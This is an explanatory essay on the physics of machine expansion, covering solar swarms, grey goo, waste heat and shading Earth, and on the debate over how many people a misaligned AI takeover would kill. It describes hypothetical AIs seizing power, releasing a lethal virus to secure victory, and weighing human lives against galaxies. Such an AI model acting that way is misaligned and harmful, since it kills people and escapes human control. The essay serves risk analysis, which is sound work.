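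A solar panel at Neptune's distance receives about 1/900 of the sunlight that reaches one near Earth. Even a perfect chip, which would need less energy per bit in the cold, could therefore do only about 1/165 as much computing there. A colder computer also needs a larger radiator. The heat that a square metre can radiate falls with the fourth power of temperature, while the energy needed per bit falls only in proportion to temperature. The number of bits a machine can erase for each square metre of radiator therefore falls with the cube of temperature, so a computer running at a tenth of the absolute temperature needs a thousand times the radiator area to do the same work.

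A machine with little equipment and plenty of sunlight should stay near the Sun. Once it has captured all the Sun's light, it can get more computing from that light only by running at a lower temperature, which favors moving outward. A complete swarm at Neptune's distance could do more than five times as much computing as one at Earth's, but would have to cover 900 times the area. The outer system therefore suits a machine that has run out of sunlight to capture and still has plenty of material. It might also suit a machine that doesn't need to compute quickly, though such a machine could instead stay cool closer to the Sun by running slowly.

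### What an advantage in space implies about Earth

Companies are going into orbit because they lack land, grid connections and people's consent on Earth. Sunlight isn't scarce here, since the 175 GW that SpaceX's million satellites would use is about a millionth of the solar power that reaches Earth. Saxena reports that voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres in November 2026. Satellite executives said this strengthened the case for putting some computing in orbit. Moravec expected robot companies to leave for much the same reason, since people would make Earth expensive for them.

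But a machine that had taken over could cover the Sahara with solar panels without needing permission. Space would offer seven times the sunlight, but would also require launches, radiators and difficult repairs, so at today's costs the machine would choose the desert. A takeover could therefore make Earth more attractive to machines by removing their main reason to go elsewhere. The hope that they will leave is more plausible if people keep enough power to charge them for staying.

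Expansion into space would also begin with more industry on Earth. The chips for every orbital project come from some of the most complicated factories ever built, all of them on the ground. Google's price target is also based on launching hundreds of thousands of tonnes. Machines couldn't leave these factories behind until they could make everything in them elsewhere. Even then, Beals expects computing on Earth and in space to be "coexisting" for a long time, because each suits different jobs.

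Once machines could supply themselves from local material, gravity would affect which bodies they mined first. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes 22 times as much energy as lifting it off the Moon, and 7 times as much as lifting it off Mercury. Earth is therefore a poor place to start, and machines that needed only a modest amount of metal might never mine it. Machines that kept growing, though, would have so much energy by the time they had used up Mercury that Earth's gravity would be only a minor obstacle.

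A swarm built from Mercury would also naturally orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, where sunlight is strong and the material is close. That makes it the best place for a large machine industry, and a swarm there could shade Earth.

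## Whether living things are useful raw material, and what heat and shade would do to them

A swarm at Mercury's distance could kill nearly all life on Earth without using any of it. People who fear superintelligence often worry more about being used as fuel or raw material. In Soares's parable the machine burns the whole biosphere for fuel, and Yudkowsky's best-known sentence on the subject is about the atoms in our bodies. Biologists know roughly how much living matter there is, so we can estimate what a machine would gain by taking it.

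### How much carbon living things hold

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimate in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, give or take a factor of 1.7. Plants hold 450 billion tonnes of it, bacteria 70 billion and animals 2 billion. Humans hold 60 million tonnes, less than the carbon in the coal mined in a week.

The table compares this with other stores. The figures for coal, seawater and rock come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), and the rock figure is rough.

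| Where the carbon is | Carbon (kg) | Compared with living things |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 1/9,000 |
| All living things | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | |
| Coal | 1–2 × 10¹⁶ | 18–36 times |
| Carbon dioxide dissolved in the sea | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 70 times |
| Earth's rocks | about 10¹⁹ | 18,000 times |
| Venus's atmosphere | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | over 200,000 times |

The figure for Venus follows from the pressure at its surface, because that pressure is just the weight of the gas above. Multiplying the pressure by the planet's area and dividing by its gravity gives the mass of the atmosphere:

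9.2 × 10⁶ × 4.6 × 10¹⁴ / 8.87 = 4.8 × 10²⁰ kg

About 97% of this is carbon dioxide, which is 12/44 carbon by mass, so it contains 1.3 × 10²⁰ kg of carbon.

Living things look no better as fuel. Dry plant matter is about half carbon, so the carbon in the biosphere corresponds to roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of dry matter. At 19 million joules per kilogram, the value Freitas gives for wood, burning all of it would release 2 × 10²² joules. Earth intercepts that much energy from sunlight in a day and a half, and the Sun emits that much in 55 millionths of a second.

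### Why a machine might use it anyway

A machine that has just started building can't yet use the Sun's full output and would need months to reach Venus, so resources near its first factories might matter more to it. The same 2 × 10²² joules would cover humanity's energy use for 35 years, and more than half of the biosphere's carbon is above ground, where a machine could collect it without digging.

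Living matter is also a concentrated source of carbon. Freitas puts it at 23% carbon by weight, against 0.032% for the average rock in Earth's crust, and writes that replicators would treat it as "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy". Limestone, at 12% carbon, is a somewhat fairer comparison, since nobody looking for carbon would mine average rock. But the carbon in limestone has in effect already burned, so a machine would have to use energy to turn it into anything useful, whereas wood supplies energy along with the carbon.

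Coal does that too, and there is far more of it. Living things are also a poor source of most of what today's machines contain. Silicon makes up 28% of the crust but less than 0.03% of a human body, and the difference for aluminium is much greater. So the case for using living matter is strongest for machines that consist mostly of carbon and need material very quickly.

Even machines that could use living things as raw material would not gain much time by doing so. If a 100-tonne factory and its copies doubled in number every year, they would together weigh as much as all living things after about 34 years. Consuming all living things without waste would then supply enough material for only one more doubling. The next doubling would need twice as much, so the machines would have to start mining rock anyway.

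An indifferent machine would still take a small gain if it gave up nothing to get it. But if it has a limited number of diggers, it has to choose where to send them, and a coal seam or a quarry will usually be the better choice. Forests seem most at risk when the machine is small and they happen to be the nearest fuel, and when it is so large that it is taking everything.

### Replicators that feed on living matter

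The best-known scenario in which machines do consume the biosphere comes from K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler warned that tiny self-replicating machines might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People called this "grey goo". Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, renamed it global ecophagy and tried to calculate how fast it could happen.

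He started with the smallest machine he thought could make copies of itself from living matter, which would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, one such replicator could turn the biosphere into more replicators and sludge in about two hours. The wind would take longer, about a month, to carry replicators from a single place to the far side of the world, but releasing them at 10,000 places could cut this to six hours.

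Freitas found that heat would set a tighter limit than travel. Following Drexler, he assumed that building a kilogram of replicators from living matter would give off about 100 million joules. He added this heat to the sunlight Earth receives and used the Stefan–Boltzmann law to calculate how hot the planet would get. If the replicators had to keep Earth's average temperature at or below 300 K, they would reach the limit when they weighed only 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of the biosphere by his estimate. Converting the rest would take about 17 more doublings. Each would take twice as long as the one before, because twice as many machines would have to be built under the same limit on heat output. The remaining doublings would take about seven months in total.

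In Freitas's main estimate, replicators that warm the planet by only 4 K take about 20 months to consume Earth's living matter. He thought 4 K was about the smallest rise that monitoring would detect immediately. In his table, however, 20 months is the time for the last doubling alone, and by his own rule the whole heat-limited phase would last twice as long. He also assumed twice as much living matter as Bar-On and colleagues later found. The two corrections cancel out, so 20 months is about right.

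Slower replicators would produce less heat but would have to destroy plants faster than they grew back. Freitas estimates that this means removing between 0.4 and 10% of the biosphere each year. People could find these replicators by sampling soil, air and seawater. He concludes that vigilant monitoring would detect every version he examined early enough for a defence, and recommends using infrared satellites to watch for unexplained warm spots.

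His limit on speed is physical, so it would also apply to a superintelligence, unless the superintelligence found much more efficient chemistry. But the limit wouldn't protect anyone from a machine that let Earth overheat. Replicators that heated Earth to the boiling point of water could complete their last doubling in about 12 days, and the heat would kill most living things before the replicators consumed them.

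Detection is useful only if somebody can act on it. Freitas imagines defenders whose robots are no better than the attackers', but who build overwhelming numbers of them in advance. He calculates that checking every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year would take 10²¹ microscopic robots, which would fit into about 1,000 cubic metres and run on 10 GW. That is surprisingly little material and power. But the patrol would also put a robot within reach of every cell in every human body, so a misaligned machine that took control of it wouldn't need to build its own weapon.

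### What became of the fear

In one of the first responses, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly dealt in generalities, but was unconvinced and listed several concerns. Another early reply on the same mailing list, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that the same technology would produce fast jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons long before anyone could spread replicators across the biosphere. Even if Freitas was right in every detail, people would have to survive those first. The later book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats Freitas's conclusion that defences should be feasible but will take significant effort to develop and deploy.

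Drexler himself stopped treating the grey goo scenario as a practical worry, and in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) he called it "an obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had argued that factories that don't copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to build things atom by atom, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering needed for a runaway replicator. He now pictured such a factory as a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He still accepted that physics allows runaway replication, but thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with such powerful technology.

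Drexler's argument carries over fairly well to superintelligence. A machine trying to build more computers would also find it easier to feed purified material into a factory than to design a robot that can digest both oak trees and jellyfish. It might still build such robots as weapons, though it would probably have simpler weapons available. But Drexler was arguing against small replicators that feed on their surroundings, and his argument doesn't apply to large factories that build more large factories, which can do just as much damage without touching a living thing.

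### Dust that eats nothing alive

Freitas described one such replicator, "gray dust," which would float in the air, run on sunlight and build copies of itself from carbon dioxide. It would multiply until the particles shaded one another, by which time hardly any light would reach the ground.

For the smallest particle that could survive the ultraviolet light, Freitas's figures imply about 370 million tonnes of dust. It would contain 1/2,400 as much carbon as living things do, and all of that could come from the air, so protecting every forest from being eaten would not prevent it. The dust would block 1% of the sunlight in less than two days and the rest in another three and a half hours. These times assume that the dust copies itself every 46 minutes, which is optimistic, and Freitas considered dust made almost entirely from air very difficult to build.

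### How much heat Earth can take

Industry doesn't need dust or replicators to kill what lives around it, because every watt it uses ends up as heat. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight it receives and absorbs the rest. Averaged over the whole surface, it absorbs

1,361 × 0.7 / 4 = 238 W/m²

and must radiate the same amount back into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, it therefore has an effective temperature, the temperature it appears to have from space, of

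*T* = (238 / 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^¼ = 255 K

If industry released another 238 watts per square metre, the planet would have to radiate twice as much, and its effective temperature would rise by a factor of 2^¼, or 1.19, to 303 K. The greenhouse effect keeps the surface warmer than the effective temperature. If the surface warmed in the same proportion, its average temperature would rise from 288 K to 342 K, or 69°C.

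Over the whole planet, 238 watts per square metre comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W, about 6,400 times the power people use now. Reaching that level would take a little under 13 doublings. People would need about five centuries at their present rate of growth, while machines that doubled their energy use every year would need about 13 years.

Most of the harm would come earlier. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use the same balance to estimate how long a growing civilisation can stay on its planet. They pick out three levels of warming from earlier research. A rapid rise of about 6 K might be enough to make global biodiversity collapse. At 12 K, heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. When the surface reaches about 330 K, water vapour rises high enough for the planet to start losing its oceans. Their formula gives the heat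 needed for each:

| Warming of the surface | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings of present energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 9% | 9 |
| 12 K | 18% | 10 |
| 42 K (surface at 330 K) | 72% | 12 |
| 54 K | 100% | 13 |

Only three doublings separate the possible collapse of biodiversity from the loss of the oceans. The formula probably underestimates the warming, since it leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would add to it. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to a forecast for the United States and western Europe, they got 0.36 K, whereas detailed climate simulations had given about 0.5 K. Waste heat is a minor problem now, at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added.

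How much the planet would warm depends largely on where the energy comes from. Solar panels on the ground use light that would mostly have warmed the planet anyway, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. The most they could add is about 27 K, if perfectly black panels covered the entire surface. That would be terrible, and the panels would already have killed the plants beneath them. Nuclear fusion and power beamed down from a swarm have no such limit on how much they could heat the planet.

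Lovelock thought that machines would protect the climate for their own sake, and they might eventually have to if the oceans were boiling away. But chips can run at 69°C, a temperature forests couldn't survive, so a machine could heat the planet enough to kill nearly all visible life well before the heat caused it much trouble.

### What a swarm does to Earth's light

Armstrong and Sandberg propose turning half of Mercury into solar collectors. These would have a total area of about 4.2 × 10²² square metres, the same as a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, so the swarm they describe could block practically all the sunlight on its way to Earth. At the growth rate they calculate, it would go from catching 1% of the light to catching all of it in under five years.

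A swarm could darken Earth without anyone deciding to do so. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) suggests that a swarm might need no central planning and could arise from many independent groups whose energy demands kept growing. Each group would block only a tiny part of the light.

The collectors would absorb sunlight and give off its energy as infrared. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) finds that machines gain very little by using more material than a small sphere needs, which favours a compact, hot swarm well inside Earth's orbit.

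If such a swarm radiated equally in all directions, Earth would still receive about 1,361 watts per square metre, but from a shell at around 630 K instead of a star at nearly 5,800 K. Almost all of that energy would be infrared, with a peak wavelength of 4.6 micrometres. Plants use light between about 0.4 and 0.7 micrometres, and they would get less of that light than they now get from a full moon.

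So Earth might go dark without freezing solid. If it absorbed all the infrared, its effective temperature would be 278 K, somewhat higher than today's. The surface could still be colder than today, because the air would absorb much of the infrared before it reached the ground and the greenhouse effect would weaken. Working out the actual weather would take a climate model. Whatever the weather, plants would die without sunlight, and nearly all animals depend on them for food. The main survivors would be bacteria deep underground, which hold about a tenth of the biosphere's carbon.

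Earth would freeze if the machines sent their heat somewhere else, such as out of the plane in which the planets orbit. Losing 8% of its sunlight would cool the surface by about 6 K, roughly the difference between now and the last ice age, and spreading ice would cool it further by reflecting more of the remaining light. If Earth lost all its sunlight, heat from its interior would keep the surface at only about 30 K, cold enough to freeze the air. The oceans would take more than a century to freeze through, even if they kept losing heat as fast as Earth does today, and some water might stay liquid around volcanic vents.

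A swarm just outside Earth's orbit would heat the planet rather than shade it. Plain black collectors there would have to reach 394 K to radiate the Sun's output into space. Their inner faces would also radiate heat onto Earth from every direction, at four times the average intensity of sunlight, and would heat it past the boiling point of water.

Heat and shade can also offset each other's effect on temperature. If a swarm blocked 9% of Earth's sunlight while industry on the ground released the same amount of heat, the average temperature would stay the same. If the swarm blocked all the sunlight and industry released that much heat, the average temperature still wouldn't change much, even though every plant on Earth would be dead.

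### What machines and living things would compete for

Suppose machines started with as much power as people use today and kept doubling it on Earth. If they used solar panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity, the panels would cover the Sahara after about four doublings and all the ice-free land after about eight. If they used fusion or beamed power instead, they could leave most of the land alone, but their waste heat would reach the 6 K level after nine doublings. They would need more than 37 doublings to have a swarm that could catch 1% of the Sun's light.

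The first serious conflict between machines and living things would be over land or over Earth's capacity to shed heat, depending on how the machines got their energy. At temperatures living things can survive, Earth can shed only about 10¹⁶ watts more than it does now, and a single machine industry could use all of that. The carbon in living things would hardly matter, and Earth's rock is more valuable as raw material than its forests. But half of Mercury would provide enough material to capture all the Sun's light, so a machine whose main goal was energy would have little reason to dig up Earth too. It would still have a use for the rock if its goal were to build as many computers as possible.

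This order assumes that the machines expand on Earth. If they built their industry on the Moon or Mercury from early on, they could avoid Earth's limits on land and heat, and sunlight would be the first resource that they and living things both needed.

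## What sparing humanity would cost, and whether a machine would pay it

Machines that built a swarm close to the Sun could leave a gap for Earth's light and lose less than a billionth of their power. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77. The comparison shows that a small loss doesn't give an indifferent machine a reason to spare Earth, but it doesn't cover a machine that cares about people very slightly.

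In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He expects about half of those alive to die, on average, and puts the chance that everyone dies at 25%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, and all of his probabilities are guesses.

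Greenblatt defines extinction as every human being dying within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts people as dead if the AIs scan and upload them, unless they would accept it on reflection, or if the AIs rewire their minds until they are effectively somebody else.

### How people would die

Greenblatt expects deaths from three causes. AIs might kill people to win power or keep it, and other AIs might kill many more in failed attempts. After a successful takeover, industrial expansion might kill people by boiling the oceans or using up the planet. Training might also leave the AIs with odd preferences about humans, so that they want people dead or remade.

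An AI's slight wish to keep people alive would protect them mainly from its industrial expansion. Suppose an AI values our survival at a billionth of everything it hopes to gain, and releasing a lethal virus would raise its chance of winning from 98% to 99%. The extra percentage point is worth ten million times as much to the AI as our survival, so it releases the virus. Once it has won, people are hardly a threat, and it would give up very little by sparing them.

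It is hard to guess how many people would die in the takeover itself. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says the history of coups lowered his estimate, because coups tend to kill a small share of a country's people. Other commenters reply that coup leaders want a population to rule and trading partners who won't impose sanctions, and an AI might need neither. One suggests that an AI with enough working robots could start a nuclear war. Greenblatt guesses that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. He adds that mass killing may never help an AI that gains power gradually, since it would provoke a stronger response.

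### The price of a delay

Sparing people would mainly slow an AI down. An AI that ignored people could run its first factories on Earth at full speed. To keep people alive, it would have to pause while it built shelters and moved them in, which Greenblatt thinks would probably take less than a month. To keep Earth habitable, it would have to do more of its early building in space. He estimates that this would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one.

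Delay matters to a machine with very large ambitions because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of waiting puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of what we could reach. The table applies this rate to several delays.

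| What the delay might buy | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| People in shelters | 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| A habitable Earth | 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| A habitable Earth, at Greenblatt's upper figure | 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| A habitable Earth, if Greenblatt is badly wrong | 100 years | 1 in 50 million |

So Greenblatt's claim that preserving Earth would probably use up less than a billionth of long-run resources is consistent with the delays he estimates. He suggests that keeping people only as uploads might use up about a trillionth. At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of less than two days, which seems very fast for scanning 8 billion brains, and Greenblatt says in the comments that the delays for uploads and shelters look comparable. Matolcsi adds that if aliens are expanding towards us, they would claim some of the territory first,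 and a year's delay might lose as much as one part in 100 million.

The length of the delay depends on how fast the machines can double their industry. If sparing Earth forced them to start again in space with a thousandth of the industry they could have had, they would need ten doublings to catch up. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten weeks at one a week. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thought that people who expect progress as fast as Soares does should expect a delay of hours or days.

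Soares also suggests that an AI would burn the biosphere to speed up its expansion. But living things hold only about as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in a day and a half, and Christiano calls the gain a rounding error compared with the delay.

After the early rush, sparing people would take almost none of the machine's resources. More than 10²¹ stars are within reach, and leaving one of them to people would matter far less to a patient machine than the month it spent building shelters.

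### When a small motive isn't enough

One of Greenblatt's three reasons why an AI that cared slightly about people might still let them die is that it might be impatient. An AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would lose 0.4% of the value of its plans by delaying them a month. A patient AI would lose one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt treats a loss above one part in a million as enough to cause trouble, and a discount rate of only 0.0012% a year would be enough to reach that level. He adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to seize power, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won, and would be more willing to make deals with people.

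Several AIs might also be racing one another. Suppose two of equal size double every year, and one pauses for a month to build shelters. Its share of the resources falls from 50% to 48.6%, a loss of nearly 3%. The two together lose almost nothing from the pause. Both would do better by agreeing to spare people, but they might not trust each other enough. Christiano thinks a conflict of this kind is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

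Finally, the AI might never get round to sparing humanity. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. He thinks AIs running an enormous industrial expansion might do better, and considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

### How the guesses add up

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive fails. The chance that people have this protection and that it works is then

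0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He also allows a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. That cuts the failure rate to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. After adding a little for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

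| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | no figure |
| The takeover, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% |

If the three chances of extinction are independent, they combine to a little over 22%, which he rounds up. He then guesses that 35% of people die in the cases where humanity survives, which gives

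0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

Greenblatt has revised these estimates considerably. In a comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that the AIs would kill more than 99% of people, and he later cut that estimate to 20%. In the comments on his own notes, he later raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%.

They also depend heavily on the 85%. One reader of the notes liked the reasoning but put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10 to 15%. With 12% in place of 85%, the protection works only about 10% of the time, and expansion probably kills most people in the other 90%. That reader and Greenblatt can agree about the galaxies, the shelters and the delays and still reach opposite conclusions.

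Greenblatt doubts that people should act differently depending on whether machines would spare them, because they would lose control of the future either way. Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of AI, had argued in a comment on Soares's post that the question matters for honesty. He said that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies. Falsely telling them that they will almost certainly die, he argued, would be like a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone.

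### Slight care left over from training

The simplest source of a small motive to spare humanity is the AI's own preferences. Soares's post argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them, but Christiano replied that complete indifference is a strong assumption. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity would gladly spend more than that on many things, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods people are fairly sure don't exist. Training shapes preferences messily, so an AI might easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it. Christiano could understand someone putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not 10%.

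His comparison is weaker than it looks. Humanity spends $100 on almost anything because, among 8 billion people, someone cares about it. A single mind doesn't contain a separate enthusiast for each cause, unless it is as divided as we are.

Soares accepts that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might also end the suffering of wild animals and adjust the scenery to their taste, which would change the nature they started with. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes makes the same point about pets, noting that a plush toy can satisfy some of the wish for one. Another warns that anyone who considers an AI's small motives must also consider peculiar ones. An AI might want to fill Earth with rewarding work for a personal assistant, or maximise how law-abiding it is.

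Greenblatt means a different kind of care, respect for what existing beings want. An imitation can't satisfy that, because the people it replaces wanted to live. He expects that humans who had spread through space wouldn't kill aliens for their planet if the aliens wanted to stay on it. A critic replies that many humans would demand an invasion if the aliens wanted to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. That shows respect has limits, but the limit here comes from concern for the children. An AI that respected people's wishes would need some comparable objection to their going on with their lives before it overrode those wishes.

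### How much a slight preference buys

Another commenter objects that Greenblatt has confused caring slightly about something with giving up a small share of one's resources for it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends all the grocery money on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with people to the same world without them, and still choose three more galaxies over keeping the people.

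The loss does look different as a number of stars than as a fraction. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, a month's delay loses 25 billion of them, or about three for each person alive. One reader of the Redwood Research notes suggests that an AI would slow its expansion to save us if it counted each human death as a loss of one unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. But 8 billion lives would then be worth 8 million stars, and at Ord's rate the AI would lose that many in a 14-minute delay.

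Greenblatt replies that by slight care he means a willingness to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He agrees that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the people already using some of it. A machine that gives up three galaxies for us cares about us quite a lot by ordinary standards, so his 85% depends on more care than the word "slight" suggests.

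### Buyers the machine might meet later

An AI that didn't care about people might still preserve them because, as it spread, it could meet alien civilisations willing to pay for humanity's survival. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record our brains and sell the recordings, but he doesn't think this is what people have in mind when they ask why it wouldn't leave us alone.

One of Greenblatt's critics thinks a recording of humanity would also be better to keep for sale than living people. A buyer who wanted living people could revive them from the recording, and a curious collector might prefer an untouched copy to people who had spent a million years in a shelter. The AI would have to decide before it knew who the buyers were, so it would choose the version that suited most of them. Greenblatt answers that a buyer who cared about people would also care that most of them don't want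 to be scanned, and would pay a little extra for that. The critic suspects that advanced aliens would regard our wishes more as we regard a tree's than a dog's.

Greenblatt later estimated a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about us on their own to use one ten-billionth of their resources on us. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to do so, provided that the AIs care about such trades and nobody outbids those who want humans spared. If both conditions hold and the two motives are independent, the chance that at least one is sufficient is 84%, close to his original 85%. If there is only a 50% chance that the conditions hold, the figure drops to 59%. He also admits that the two motives are linked, since evidence that kindness is rare among minds would make both kind AIs and kind buyers less likely.

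### Trade without contact

In some of the trades Greenblatt has in mind, the two sides never meet. Suppose two people in sealed rooms know each other well enough to predict what the other will do. Each has a button, and pressing it costs them £1 and gives the other person £10. Suppose also that each will press only if they predict that the other will. Both can then press and gain £9 each without communicating. Philosophers call this *acausal trade* because neither side's action causes the other's.

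The people who might rescue us this way live in other versions of history. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the universe into branches, and in some branches people may have built a superintelligence that does what they intended. They could devote part of their universe to our AI's goals, on condition that it spares the people here.

Matolcsi turns this into a plan. If humanity succeeds, it should run many simulations of societies about to build AI, realistic enough to fool a young machine that has just taken over. The simulators give the machine ten planets in the real universe if it leaves people free on Earth and binds itself to do so for at least a billion years. It must bind itself before it becomes clever enough to test whether its world is real. If it harms people or starts testing before it has bound itself, it gets at most a server to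 run on.

A real AI that takes over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it puts the chance at *s* and wants as many planets as possible, being kind gains it ten planets with probability *s* and costs it one with probability 1 − *s*. Kindness pays when

10*s* > 1 − *s*

which means whenever *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Since the real cost is probably a delay, Matolcsi would raise the payment to match. He would also reduce it in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover, but he admits that a few planets wouldn't deter an AI in a hurry to beat its rivals to the rest of the universe.

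The plan has a clear advantage over a bargain with the AI itself because it doesn't rely on the AI's word. Matolcsi's simulators check what the AI has done before they reward it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have neither a human sense of honour nor any practical reason to keep its word to us.

### Whether the survivors could afford it

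Soares replied to Matolcsi that the simulations do no real work and that the question is whether the surviving branches are rich enough. Let *p* be the share of branches in which humanity succeeds, and *c* the share of its universe that an AI gives up by sparing people. To make the deal worthwhile for an AI that wants as much as possible, the survivors must give up a share of their own universe greater than

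*c*(1 − *p*) / *p*

With a year's delay, *c* is one part in 5 billion. If a tenth of the branches succeed, the survivors would have to give up less than two billionths of what they own. If only one branch in 10 billion succeeds, they would have to give up two universes.

Soares thinks success could be rarer still. We may not know whether humanity can succeed, but he suspects the answer is more or less settled, so nearly all branches starting from today end the same way. If success needed 75 more lucky quantum coin flips, one branch in 2⁷⁵ (about 4 × 10²²) would survive, and even by trading away everything it had, it couldn't get the others a single star.

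Greenblatt and Matolcsi answered that Soares can't believe this and also think his own work is worthwhile. Quantum chance probably affected which people were born a few decades ago, including Soares. If his existence lowers the risk by even one part in 10 billion, a little luck back then changed the odds by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares replied that his figure was more plausible for branches that split off a few years ago than for those from decades ago. This concedes a lot, because survivors in the older branches would still include many people with a personal reason to save us. But Greenblatt agrees that a success rate of one in 10 billion would make the trade difficult, and the formula suggests that the trade would then require more than the survivors could offer.

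Soares also expects AIs in other doomed branches to compete for the same planets, because they want staples made there. He thinks civilisations that separated from ours long ago would have an enormous number of lost populations to rescue and no special reason to choose ours. So he would still say that AI will kill us all, with the caveat that aliens might trade for recordings of our brains.

Other readers doubted that the simulations would work. An AI that won could run simulations of its own, in which young AIs that pursue their goals come to no harm, and so reassure its earlier self. Matolcsi answers that it would have to outbid the humans, some of whom would give up far more than a planet to save Earth. Another objection was that nobody today can bind people in the distant future to give up planets for this, just as a child can't commit the adult they become to spending a fortune on comics.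 Matolcsi thinks a child who asked for only one part in 100 million of the fortune would probably get it. That seems right if the adult is sentimental, but an AI would have to guess whether our descendants would be sentimental too.

### Whether half of humanity could die

The researcher John Clark Levin objected in 2026 that Greenblatt's estimate gives too much weight to outcomes in which billions die and billions live. Levin expects either few deaths or something close to extinction. He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would resist, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard. He also doubts that a rogue AI would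 calculate as coolly as Greenblatt assumes, since today's models often seem deluded or malicious when they defy people.

Levin's overall probabilities include the possibility that no takeover happens:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in something like a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people killed | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% killed | 63% |

Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. He seems to count only the first two outcomes as takeovers. If the middle outcome kills half of humanity on average, that gives (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. On that reading, nearly all of Levin's peaceful outcomes are ones in which AIs never seize power, and he gives almost no probability to a takeover that kills few people.

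His point about resistance is convincing for an AI that is only slightly stronger than humanity, but less so once the AI holds all the power, as Greenblatt assumes. An AI that can boil the oceans can probably force people into shelters. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep humans from causing it serious trouble with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt's 50% is an average, so it would be the same if half of all takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed nobody.

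### Whether any care survives a takeover

Levin thinks it unlikely that an AI would care enough about people to take their power without killing them, yet too little to mind killing billions by accident. That combination is less strange if the AI's care amounts to a small budget of resources for people, which could cover shelters and nothing more. So this disagreement also depends on whether a machine that has seized power still cares about people, and in what way.

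Greenblatt expects a small preference for respecting existing beings to appear by default, even if developers align their AIs only enough to sell them. He notes that humans have this preference, though nobody designed them to. His opponents say that humans are one example, and that minds formed differently will want different things. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is nearly as hard as solving alignment as a whole. One sceptical reader adds that if developers managed this, there would probably be no takeover.

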